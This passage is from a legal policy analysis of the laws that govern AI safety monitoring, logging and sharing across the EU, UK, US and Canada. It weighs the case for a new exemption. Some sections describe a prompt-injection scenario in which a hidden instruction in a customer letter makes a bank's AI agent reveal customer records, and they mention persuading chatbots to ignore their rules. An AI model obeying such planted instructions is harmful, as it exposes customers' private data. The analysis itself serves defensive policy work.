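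The Commission has until the end of January 2028 to report on how the regulation is working, about nine weeks before the regulation expires. That is too little time to pass a new law if the negotiators wait for the report. The permanent law was still under negotiation in late November 2026. At least nine governments wanted it to cover known images, new images and grooming, while some others would accept only known images. The next round of talks with Parliament is due on 8 December.

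### The British defence for testing AI models

In Britain the obstacle was criminal law, under which it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, even with AI. A developer that tested whether its image model could produce such images would commit the offence if the model produced one. Without testing, it could not know whether its safeguards worked.

In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) says that the law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to "significant legal risk". The bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. The government's amendments extended that power to other harms, including extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent and advice on grooming techniques.

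According to Hanson's letter, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations creating a defence for specified offences committed during testing that the Secretary of State has authorised. The Act does not protect any tester by itself. It also makes it a crime to possess an AI model optimised to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the defence can also allow approved organisations to possess such a model to study what it can do.

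Under a defence, unlike the EU's permission, making the image remains a crime, but an authorised tester accused of it can rely on the authorisation. This suits a dangerous activity that the government wants only a few people to carry out. But it does not protect anyone the minister has not approved, such as an independent researcher who discovers the problem by accident.

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the government expects technology companies and child-safety charities to become authorised testers. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing "cannot be optional". The defence removes a company's legal excuse for not testing, but a company that prefers not to know what its model can do may still decline to test.

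### The AI Act's permission to look for bias

The AI Act's exemption resolves a conflict between equal treatment and data protection. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications and wants to know whether the software rejects Muslim applicants more often than others. To find out, the company needs to know the applicants' religion, which Article 9 of the GDPR normally forbids it to process.

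Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. It must limit reuse, control who has access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

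The company also may not let other parties access the sensitive data. This protects the applicants but makes outside inspection harder, because an independent evaluator could not simply take the records and repeat the test.

Before legislators extended the exemption in July 2026, the Commission had proposed opening it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Such an extension matters for frontier models because they do not count as high-risk on their own. But the exemption still covers only work to address bias, so a safety team cannot use it to keep a medical conversation that might help reveal a planned attack.

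The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. A provider with both this duty and the permission cannot easily cite privacy law as a reason for not looking. The message-scanning exemption and the British defence, by contrast, let companies decide whether to use them.

### The US law on cyber threats

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the broadest of these exemptions. It allows a private company to monitor its own information systems for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The company may also monitor another organisation's systems with written consent. Companies may share signs of an attack with each other and with the federal government. Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over monitoring that complies with the Act.

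Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must also protect the information it holds or receives against unauthorised access. It does not have to consult a regulator first, inform users or publish error rates.

The Act fits one of the attacks on AI agents well. A hidden instruction that makes a bank's agent reveal customer records threatens the confidentiality of information on the bank's systems, so an American bank could argue that the Act lets an outside firm monitor the agent for such instructions. The bank could also share the instruction's wording with other banks so they could search their own logs for it.

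The Act overrides state laws that restrict what it authorises, so the bank might even be able to argue that California's rule requiring everyone on a call to consent does not apply. That argument is largely untested, and a judge might hesitate to read a cybersecurity law as permission to listen to every customer's calls. The Act covers only monitoring for a cybersecurity purpose, so it would not protect a firm that also used the recordings to improve its products.

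The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat covers only threats to the security of an information system or the information on it, so the man's questions about bacteria do not qualify. It also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so persuading a chatbot to ignore its usage rules is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

The Act also lapsed, at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. It is fully in force in December 2026 only if Congress has renewed it again, which a company should confirm before relying on it for new monitoring. Its protections continue for monitoring and sharing that took place before an expiry.

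### Four designs compared

The four laws differ in how much legal risk they remove and in what they ask for in return.

| Exemption | What it grants | Who may use it | Main safeguards | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on message scanning | Permission under the ePrivacy Directive; the GDPR still applies | Providers of unencrypted messaging and webmail | Prior consultation, human checks, public reports, 12-month limit on storage | 3 April 2028 |
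| British testing defence | A defence to specified crimes, once regulations create it | Testers whom the Secretary of State authorises | Government approval; regulations can add conditions | None in the government's factsheet |
| AI Act rule on bias | Permission to use sensitive data; other GDPR rules still apply | Providers of high-risk systems, and a wider group since July 2026 | Strict necessity, restricted access, no sharing, deletion after use | None |
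| US cyber-threat law | Permission despite other laws, and immunity from lawsuits | Private companies, on their own systems or with the owner's written consent | Removal of unrelated personal information, security controls | 30 September 2026, unless Congress renewed it |

Immunity gives a company the most certainty, because it can end a lawsuit early. Google and ConverseNow had to argue in court about what their software could do with callers' words, and both cases continued. A company with immunity would still have to show that it met the statute's conditions, but would not have to win the wider argument about wiretap law.

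The EU's permission gives less certainty because it removes only one obstacle. A message service that meets every condition of Regulation 2026/1881 may still lose a case under the GDPR if a court finds its scanning disproportionate. However, the regulation requires public reporting that the American law does not, such as how often the software is wrong.

Requiring a minister's approval lets the British government exclude people it does not trust, but it would be slow for monitoring that thousands of companies carry out every day. The American approach lets any company act at once and depends more on the company's honesty. The EU's message-scanning rule falls between the two, because a company must consult its data protection authority about each technology but does not need a personal licence.

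Both exemptions with an expiry date have lapsed because legislators missed the deadline, without any finding that the exemption had failed. Companies then had to choose between stopping useful work and continuing without clear legal protection. An expiry date is meant to make legislators examine whether an exemption works. They could keep that review and avoid this problem by requiring the evidence a year before the expiry date, or by letting the exemption continue for a fixed period while they vote on its replacement.

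## The case for a new exemption, premise by premise

None of the exemptions enacted so far covers AI safety monitoring in general. One that did would let companies log what AI systems do, review the logs and share them to prevent severe harm, even where an older law now forbids it. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Some severe risks show only in stored logs.
2. Present law blocks companies from keeping or sharing those logs, or deters them.
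3. Existing exceptions and users' consent do not solve the problem.
4. Less intrusive technical methods are not good enough.
5. Safeguards can confine the exemption to its purpose.

The argument depends on all five premises. For instance, if technical methods are good enough, the law can stay as it is, however serious the risks are.

### What companies, campaigners and governments have proposed

In September 2025, the US government gave companies a good opportunity to complain about older laws. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked which federal rules unnecessarily hinder the development, deployment and adoption of AI. It pointed out that many rules assume a human operator, and gave rules on collecting, keeping and sharing data as one example.

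OpenAI asked for exemptions for testing. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wanted export-control agencies to let vetted staff work on chemical, biological and nuclear safety without a lengthy licensing process (Lehane, 2025). He also wanted the Justice Department to give companies immunity for child-safety tests under strict containment, similar to the new British defence. He proposed that Congress override state laws on frontier model safety for companies that partner with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He did not ask for changes to wiretap law or to the limits on keeping and sharing conversations.

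Two other answers were similar in this respect. CCIA, a trade body whose members include Google and Meta, reported in *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) that it had identified no federal privacy law that affects AI. ICLE listed outdated rules for pilots, cars, medical devices and credit.

Civil-liberties groups want tighter limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OSTP to withdraw its request. EPIC also helped write a model chatbot law, which New Jersey legislators used for a bill they introduced in October 2026. The bill would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limit their retention to two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Two years is about 24 times Anthropic's 30-day retention period, so a bill that EPIC praises for its strong privacy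 safeguards would still allow long retention. The restriction on profiling could matter more, because a running suspicion score for each user closely resembles a profile. EFF wants AI companies to minimise the data that police can reach, fight bulk demands in court and warn users before complying with any demand.

The Canadian government responded to the Tumbler Ridge shooting with a bill that would create a Digital Safety Act. According to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), companies would have to report their criteria and processes for telling the police about dangerous users. This duty would reveal where each company sets its threshold, but would not itself require companies to report users.

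De Mello Barreto's proposal comes closest to addressing safety logs, but it would create a limited duty to keep records, not an exemption.

### Do stored logs reveal risks that nothing else does?

The man who spread his questions about bacteria over six weeks illustrates the case for stored logs, since no single question exposed him. In a real case, Anthropic discovered an April break-in only in July, when it reviewed old test transcripts. De Mello Barreto adds that a banned user can move to another company's model, or use several models from the start, so he wants a central system for developers to warn each other.

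The Tumbler Ridge attack gives reason to doubt that longer logs would help. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's posts and about a dozen employees then reviewed them. Since employees had already read the record, a longer one would not obviously have changed OpenAI's decision. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab argues that AI providers lack the context to tell when a threat is real, and notes that the police already knew the shooter well.

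Diab's argument is strongest for violent fantasies, which can read the same whether or not the writer means them. It is weaker for technical preparation, where each further question about equipment and concealment rules out more innocent explanations. The premise is therefore plausible for a small class of slow, technical plots, though nobody outside the companies can say how small.

### How much does present law block?

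OpenAI and CCIA did not tell the White House that older laws obstruct safety monitoring, though they had good reason to if the obstruction was serious. Their silence is evidence against the premise, but OSTP had asked about barriers to developing and using AI, not to monitoring it. When NIST later asked about monitoring agents, ICLE described legal uncertainty as the central obstacle. CCIA's statement also covered only federal law, while the strictest wiretap rule is Californian and the strictest rules on keeping data are European. CCIA did complain about the GDPR, but its complaint concerned the article on automated decisions.

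The law treats keeping logs very differently from sharing them. Developers already keep extensive logs. Google, for example, stores all prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect policy violations, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026). In Europe, the sensitive data in such logs is a serious legal weakness, but no authority appears to have penalised a company for safety logging.

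The law clearly blocks some sharing. The Stored Communications Act bars an American developer from giving CAISI the bacteria conversations without consent or an emergency. California's rule on calls also blocks an outside monitor if the person on the line refuses consent. The premise is therefore true of some disclosures and some live monitoring, but there is little evidence that it is true of ordinary retention by a developer.

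### Would better consent be enough?

Users know little about who reads their conversations. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026 and found that only six let users opt out of human review. The companies documented the default for only 40% of the settings and actions audited. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) examined five providers and found that they disclose too little about sharing data with vendors, including for safety audits.

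The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of consent by terms of service. The defendant in *Chatrie* had switched on Google's location history himself, and the government argued that he had shared the data voluntarily. As NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, the majority held that people do not give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms. The ruling concerns the police, so it does not decide whether a user has consented to monitoring by a company, but lawyers will surely cite it in disputes over that question.

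An opponent of the exemption can answer that companies should instead ask users for clear consent. A developer could state on its sign-up screen that software checks every conversation, that staff may read flagged ones, and that the company may show a named government body any that suggest a plan for mass killing. The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure with a user's consent, so if the screen is clear enough, the developer might be able to send the bacteria conversations to CAISI without a new law.

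This answer works for American consumers, and companies could try it now. It does not work for the bank's Californian customer, who has never seen the developer's sign-up screen. It also works less well in Europe, where people can withdraw consent. And the more people need AI for their work, the less free their consent seems when they must either accept the terms or go without.

### Can technical methods do the job?

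Kochar and colleagues show that an agent could keep much less data. Under their rules, a record of an agent's work may be kept only as long as it is needed for the task, and nobody at the company may read it unless the user agrees or the law requires it. They built eight prototypes to test such rules. In one, a travel assistant stopped saving the trip to the user's profile and still produced the same itinerary. In another, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that respected the user's preference stopped logging, but the AI provider's log of the agent's calls hardly changed.

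These tests measured whether users still got what they asked for, so they don't show whether anyone could still detect an attack. An attacker would choose the most private setting available. Kochar and colleagues acknowledge that companies' existing controls have exceptions for security and abuse prevention, so their work is better evidence against keeping data for advertising than against keeping safety logs.

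Customer-held logs are a more serious alternative because they are designed to detect misuse. They probably make an exemption unnecessary for most large businesses. They do not help if the customer is the suspect, and they may miss a pattern that spans several customers. Consumers usually have no storage or security team, but a developer could still encrypt their conversations and let only software read them unless it flags possible misuse.

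Such a system could solve much of the problem of keeping logs, but not the problem of sharing them, because an expert at CAISI cannot judge a plot without reading the conversation. Technical methods therefore narrow the exemption needed. It could cover only the tiny share of conversations that software has flagged and a person has checked.

### Will the safeguards hold?

De Mello Barreto lists limits that legislators could impose on a monitoring scheme:

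- Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.
- Companies could not transfer unflagged conversations in bulk.
- They would have to delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could use it only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if it revealed other harm.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not expand, and users could sue over improper access or sharing.

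Critics reply that people find new uses for stored data. EFF expects police and private litigants to eventually ask for whatever a company keeps. The newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI supports this. The second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* reports that after the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, the demand grew within three months to cover a further 108 million. The Center for Democracy & Technology considers broad data retention too risky even for fighting crime.

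A statute could keep safety logs out of civil lawsuits, which would deal with the copyright example. The limit on the police is harder to maintain. Suppose software that screens for weapons research flags a chemist, and the reviewer discovers he plans to poison his wife. Few legislators would defend a law that made the reviewer keep quiet, and after the first such case they would probably amend it to allow more disclosure.

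Something similar is already happening in Canada. Geist (2026), a law professor there, warns that making companies liable for failing to report private chats would encourage more corporate surveillance. In a separate article, Geist (2026) writes that an earlier proposal on online harms was widely criticised for encouraging platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to the police. The government then added privacy safeguards, and he says it would have to dismantle them to apply that law to chatbots.

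Purpose limits are thus the least reliable of de Mello Barreto's safeguards, because later politicians can loosen them. Deletion is more reliable, because nobody can put a deleted conversation to a new use.

### The view that these laws work as intended

EPIC denies that older laws are an obstacle. It agrees with OSTP that legislators passed many of them without AI in mind, but considers this "an argument for more fulsome protections, not less". It adds that relaxing the rules now would punish companies that spent money to comply.

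This view is strong when applied to agent logs, because they are records of people. A wiretap law that allowed listening for any good reason would protect hardly anyone, since most people who listen to others think they have a good reason. The customer in California has done nothing suspicious. EFF's examples of sensitive prompts include how to get abortion pills and how to escape an abusive relationship. Someone who expects a stranger to read such a question may not ask it, and a company's safety statistics don't include questions that people were afraid to ask.

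Rare dangers make the problem worse. Lehane reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Suppose one in ten million of them, or 80 people, is seriously planning a biological attack. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000 would produce 72 correct flags and about 80,000 false ones. The probability that a flagged user is dangerous would be

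$$P = \frac{72}{72 + 80{,}000} \approx 0.09\%.$$

Supporters of monitoring can use the same numbers. If reviewers read the flagged users' earlier conversations and cleared 99% of the innocent ones, about 800 innocent people would remain alongside the 72, assuming the reviewers cleared none of the dangerous users. One referral in 12 would then involve a dangerous user, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 without the review. Reviewing stored logs would spare more than 79,000 innocent people a report to the authorities, but strangers would have to read their private conversations.

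The laws therefore protect real interests, and legislators should not assume that every obstacle is unintended. But some rules are hard to explain as privacy protection, such as the one that lets a developer give a suspect's name to a rival company but not to CAISI.

### When safety claims serve to weaken regulation

Companies may also use safety as an argument for escaping rules they dislike. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how a technology can both protect people and reduce its owner's regulatory burden. The owner may use it to move data outside the reach of an existing law, or to persuade legislators to rely on voluntary standards instead of passing a new law.

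Yew and Judge's examples include Google's 2021 comments on the draft AI Act. Google wanted the EU to prioritise privacy technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' devices without collecting their data centrally. It then argued that these technologies would make it difficult to give authorities direct access to datasets. Yew and Judge also discuss safety evaluations. Developers present these as rigorous enough to support their voluntary commitments, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the same science was so young that lawmakers should not "legislate too prescriptively, too early".

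A company that wants conversations for training has a reason to describe their storage as safety monitoring, so it could use a safety exemption to avoid rules that would otherwise apply. Two examples that don't concern logs show a similar pattern. Lehane's proposal on state laws is a close match, since a company would get relief from binding state rules in return for a voluntary partnership with CAISI. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their main products.

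Legislators who reject an exemption because they distrust the companies should also be careful about relying instead on the companies' own privacy-preserving monitoring. A developer that cannot decrypt its customers' text has less to give a regulator, and it can present this as a benefit to customers.

Yew and Judge do not argue that the technologies fail to protect people, and a self-interested company can be right about a danger. The practical answer is to limit the exemption to safety monitoring. Legislators could forbid companies to train models or improve products with the exempted logs, and require them to publish error rates and let outsiders check who opened which logs. If companies lost interest in the exemption on those terms, that would suggest they had wanted it for other purposes.

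### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

A government that wants more monitoring might prefer to require it, as it does with banks. Besides the need for legal process, de Mello Barreto identifies two reasons why the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974): the Act covered specific kinds of transactions rather than imposing general surveillance, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. He would likewise design a duty for AI companies around specific high-risk patterns.

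The analogy has become weaker since he proposed it in March 2025. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they have handed to a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend this rule to phone location data, weighing how revealing and comprehensive the data was and whether people could avoid its collection. De Mello Barreto thought AI conversations were clearly revealing, but that the last factor was the weakest argument for protecting them, because people choose to type their questions. *Chatrie* has since protected data that users chose to share, even when it covered only two hours. NC Criminal Law concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the 1976 rule for digital information.

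But *Chatrie* was about police access. A duty to keep certain records that the police can open only with a warrant is still close to what the Court accepted in 1974.

A duty to search carries more legal risk. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company does not violate it by reading its users' chats on its own initiative. The company can normally pass on what it finds, if statutes allow. But if the government requires the search, the company may become a government agent. The search would then need a warrant or a recognised exception, and without either a court may exclude the evidence. This is why the law on child abuse material requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to search for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

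Even an exemption that only permits monitoring could make it a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to test workers for drugs in some situations. The Court treated those tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal barriers, made clear that it wanted the tests and wished to share the results. A court might view a statute that cleared the way for AI monitoring and directed the findings to CAISI in the same way. The Supreme Court upheld the warrantless railway tests because of the special need for safety, so a court might also accept narrow monitoring for weapons of mass destruction.

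Whether an employee reads a flagged conversation before the police do can also affect whether the police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's files to known abuse images, but no employee looked at them before the police did. The Ninth Circuit held that the police had needed a warrant, though other appeal courts have disagreed in similar cases. A developer that wants its referral to withstand a challenge in court should therefore have an employee read the conversation first, but Private Safety Processing normally prevents OpenAI's staff from doing so.

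A duty to report only what a company finds avoids most of these problems, but may discourage companies from looking. De Mello Barreto compares this to WhatsApp, where encryption keeps Meta from detecting abuse images. An AI company could similarly limit what it can detect by running its models on users' devices or by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

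### Four remedies for the German bank

The table compares how much each of four remedies would help the German bank detect the hidden instruction in its customer's letter. The attacker may also have sent the instruction to 39 other banks.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory guidance | Confidence that the bank may keep the letter and the agent's reasoning text for a stated period | California's consent rule, and the lack of a clear exception for sensitive data |
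| Narrow exemption | Legal certainty for keeping flagged sessions and sharing them with other banks | The need for separate laws in the EU and California, and the risk that later legislators widen them |
| Duty to keep logs | A firm legal basis under the GDPR, and no argument with the works council about whether to keep the required log | Ordinary customers' records stay on file, and nobody has to read them |
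| Privacy-preserving monitoring under present law | Automated checks on text that stays with the bank | Patterns across banks, consent to the call, and the works council's agreement |

Guidance is the easiest remedy. The EU's data protection authorities could state that looking for hidden instructions is a legitimate interest and that 30 days is normally a proportionate retention period. This would help a bank whose lawyers are nervous, but courts could disagree, and guidance cannot create an exception to the ban on processing health or religious data, as an EU statute could.

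A duty to keep logs would give the bank the most certainty about storage, but it would also reduce its customers' privacy the most. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep everyone's metadata for at least six months. A rule that made banks keep the full text of every complaint would reveal much more about each customer, so legislators would have to limit it to particular risks or events.

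Privacy-preserving monitoring is available now and suits this attack well. The evidence is in a letter the bank already holds, so the bank can scan it on its own servers without recording the telephone call. If it finds the hidden instruction, it can send the attacker's wording to the other 39 banks without the customer's name or complaint. This monitoring and guidance on retention would probably give the bank most of what it needs. A narrow exemption would add some certainty, but extending it to the customer's call would reduce her privacy and produce very little evidence.

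An exemption would achieve more in the case of the man and his bacteria, where the developer has the log but cannot legally consult the government's experts about it. Congress could allow a developer to show CAISI a flagged conversation that suggests a plan for mass killing, even if the danger is not yet urgent. One of the developer's employees would have to read the conversation first, and CAISI would have to delete it within a fixed period unless a judge approved further use. The rule would not require any company to log more than it does today.
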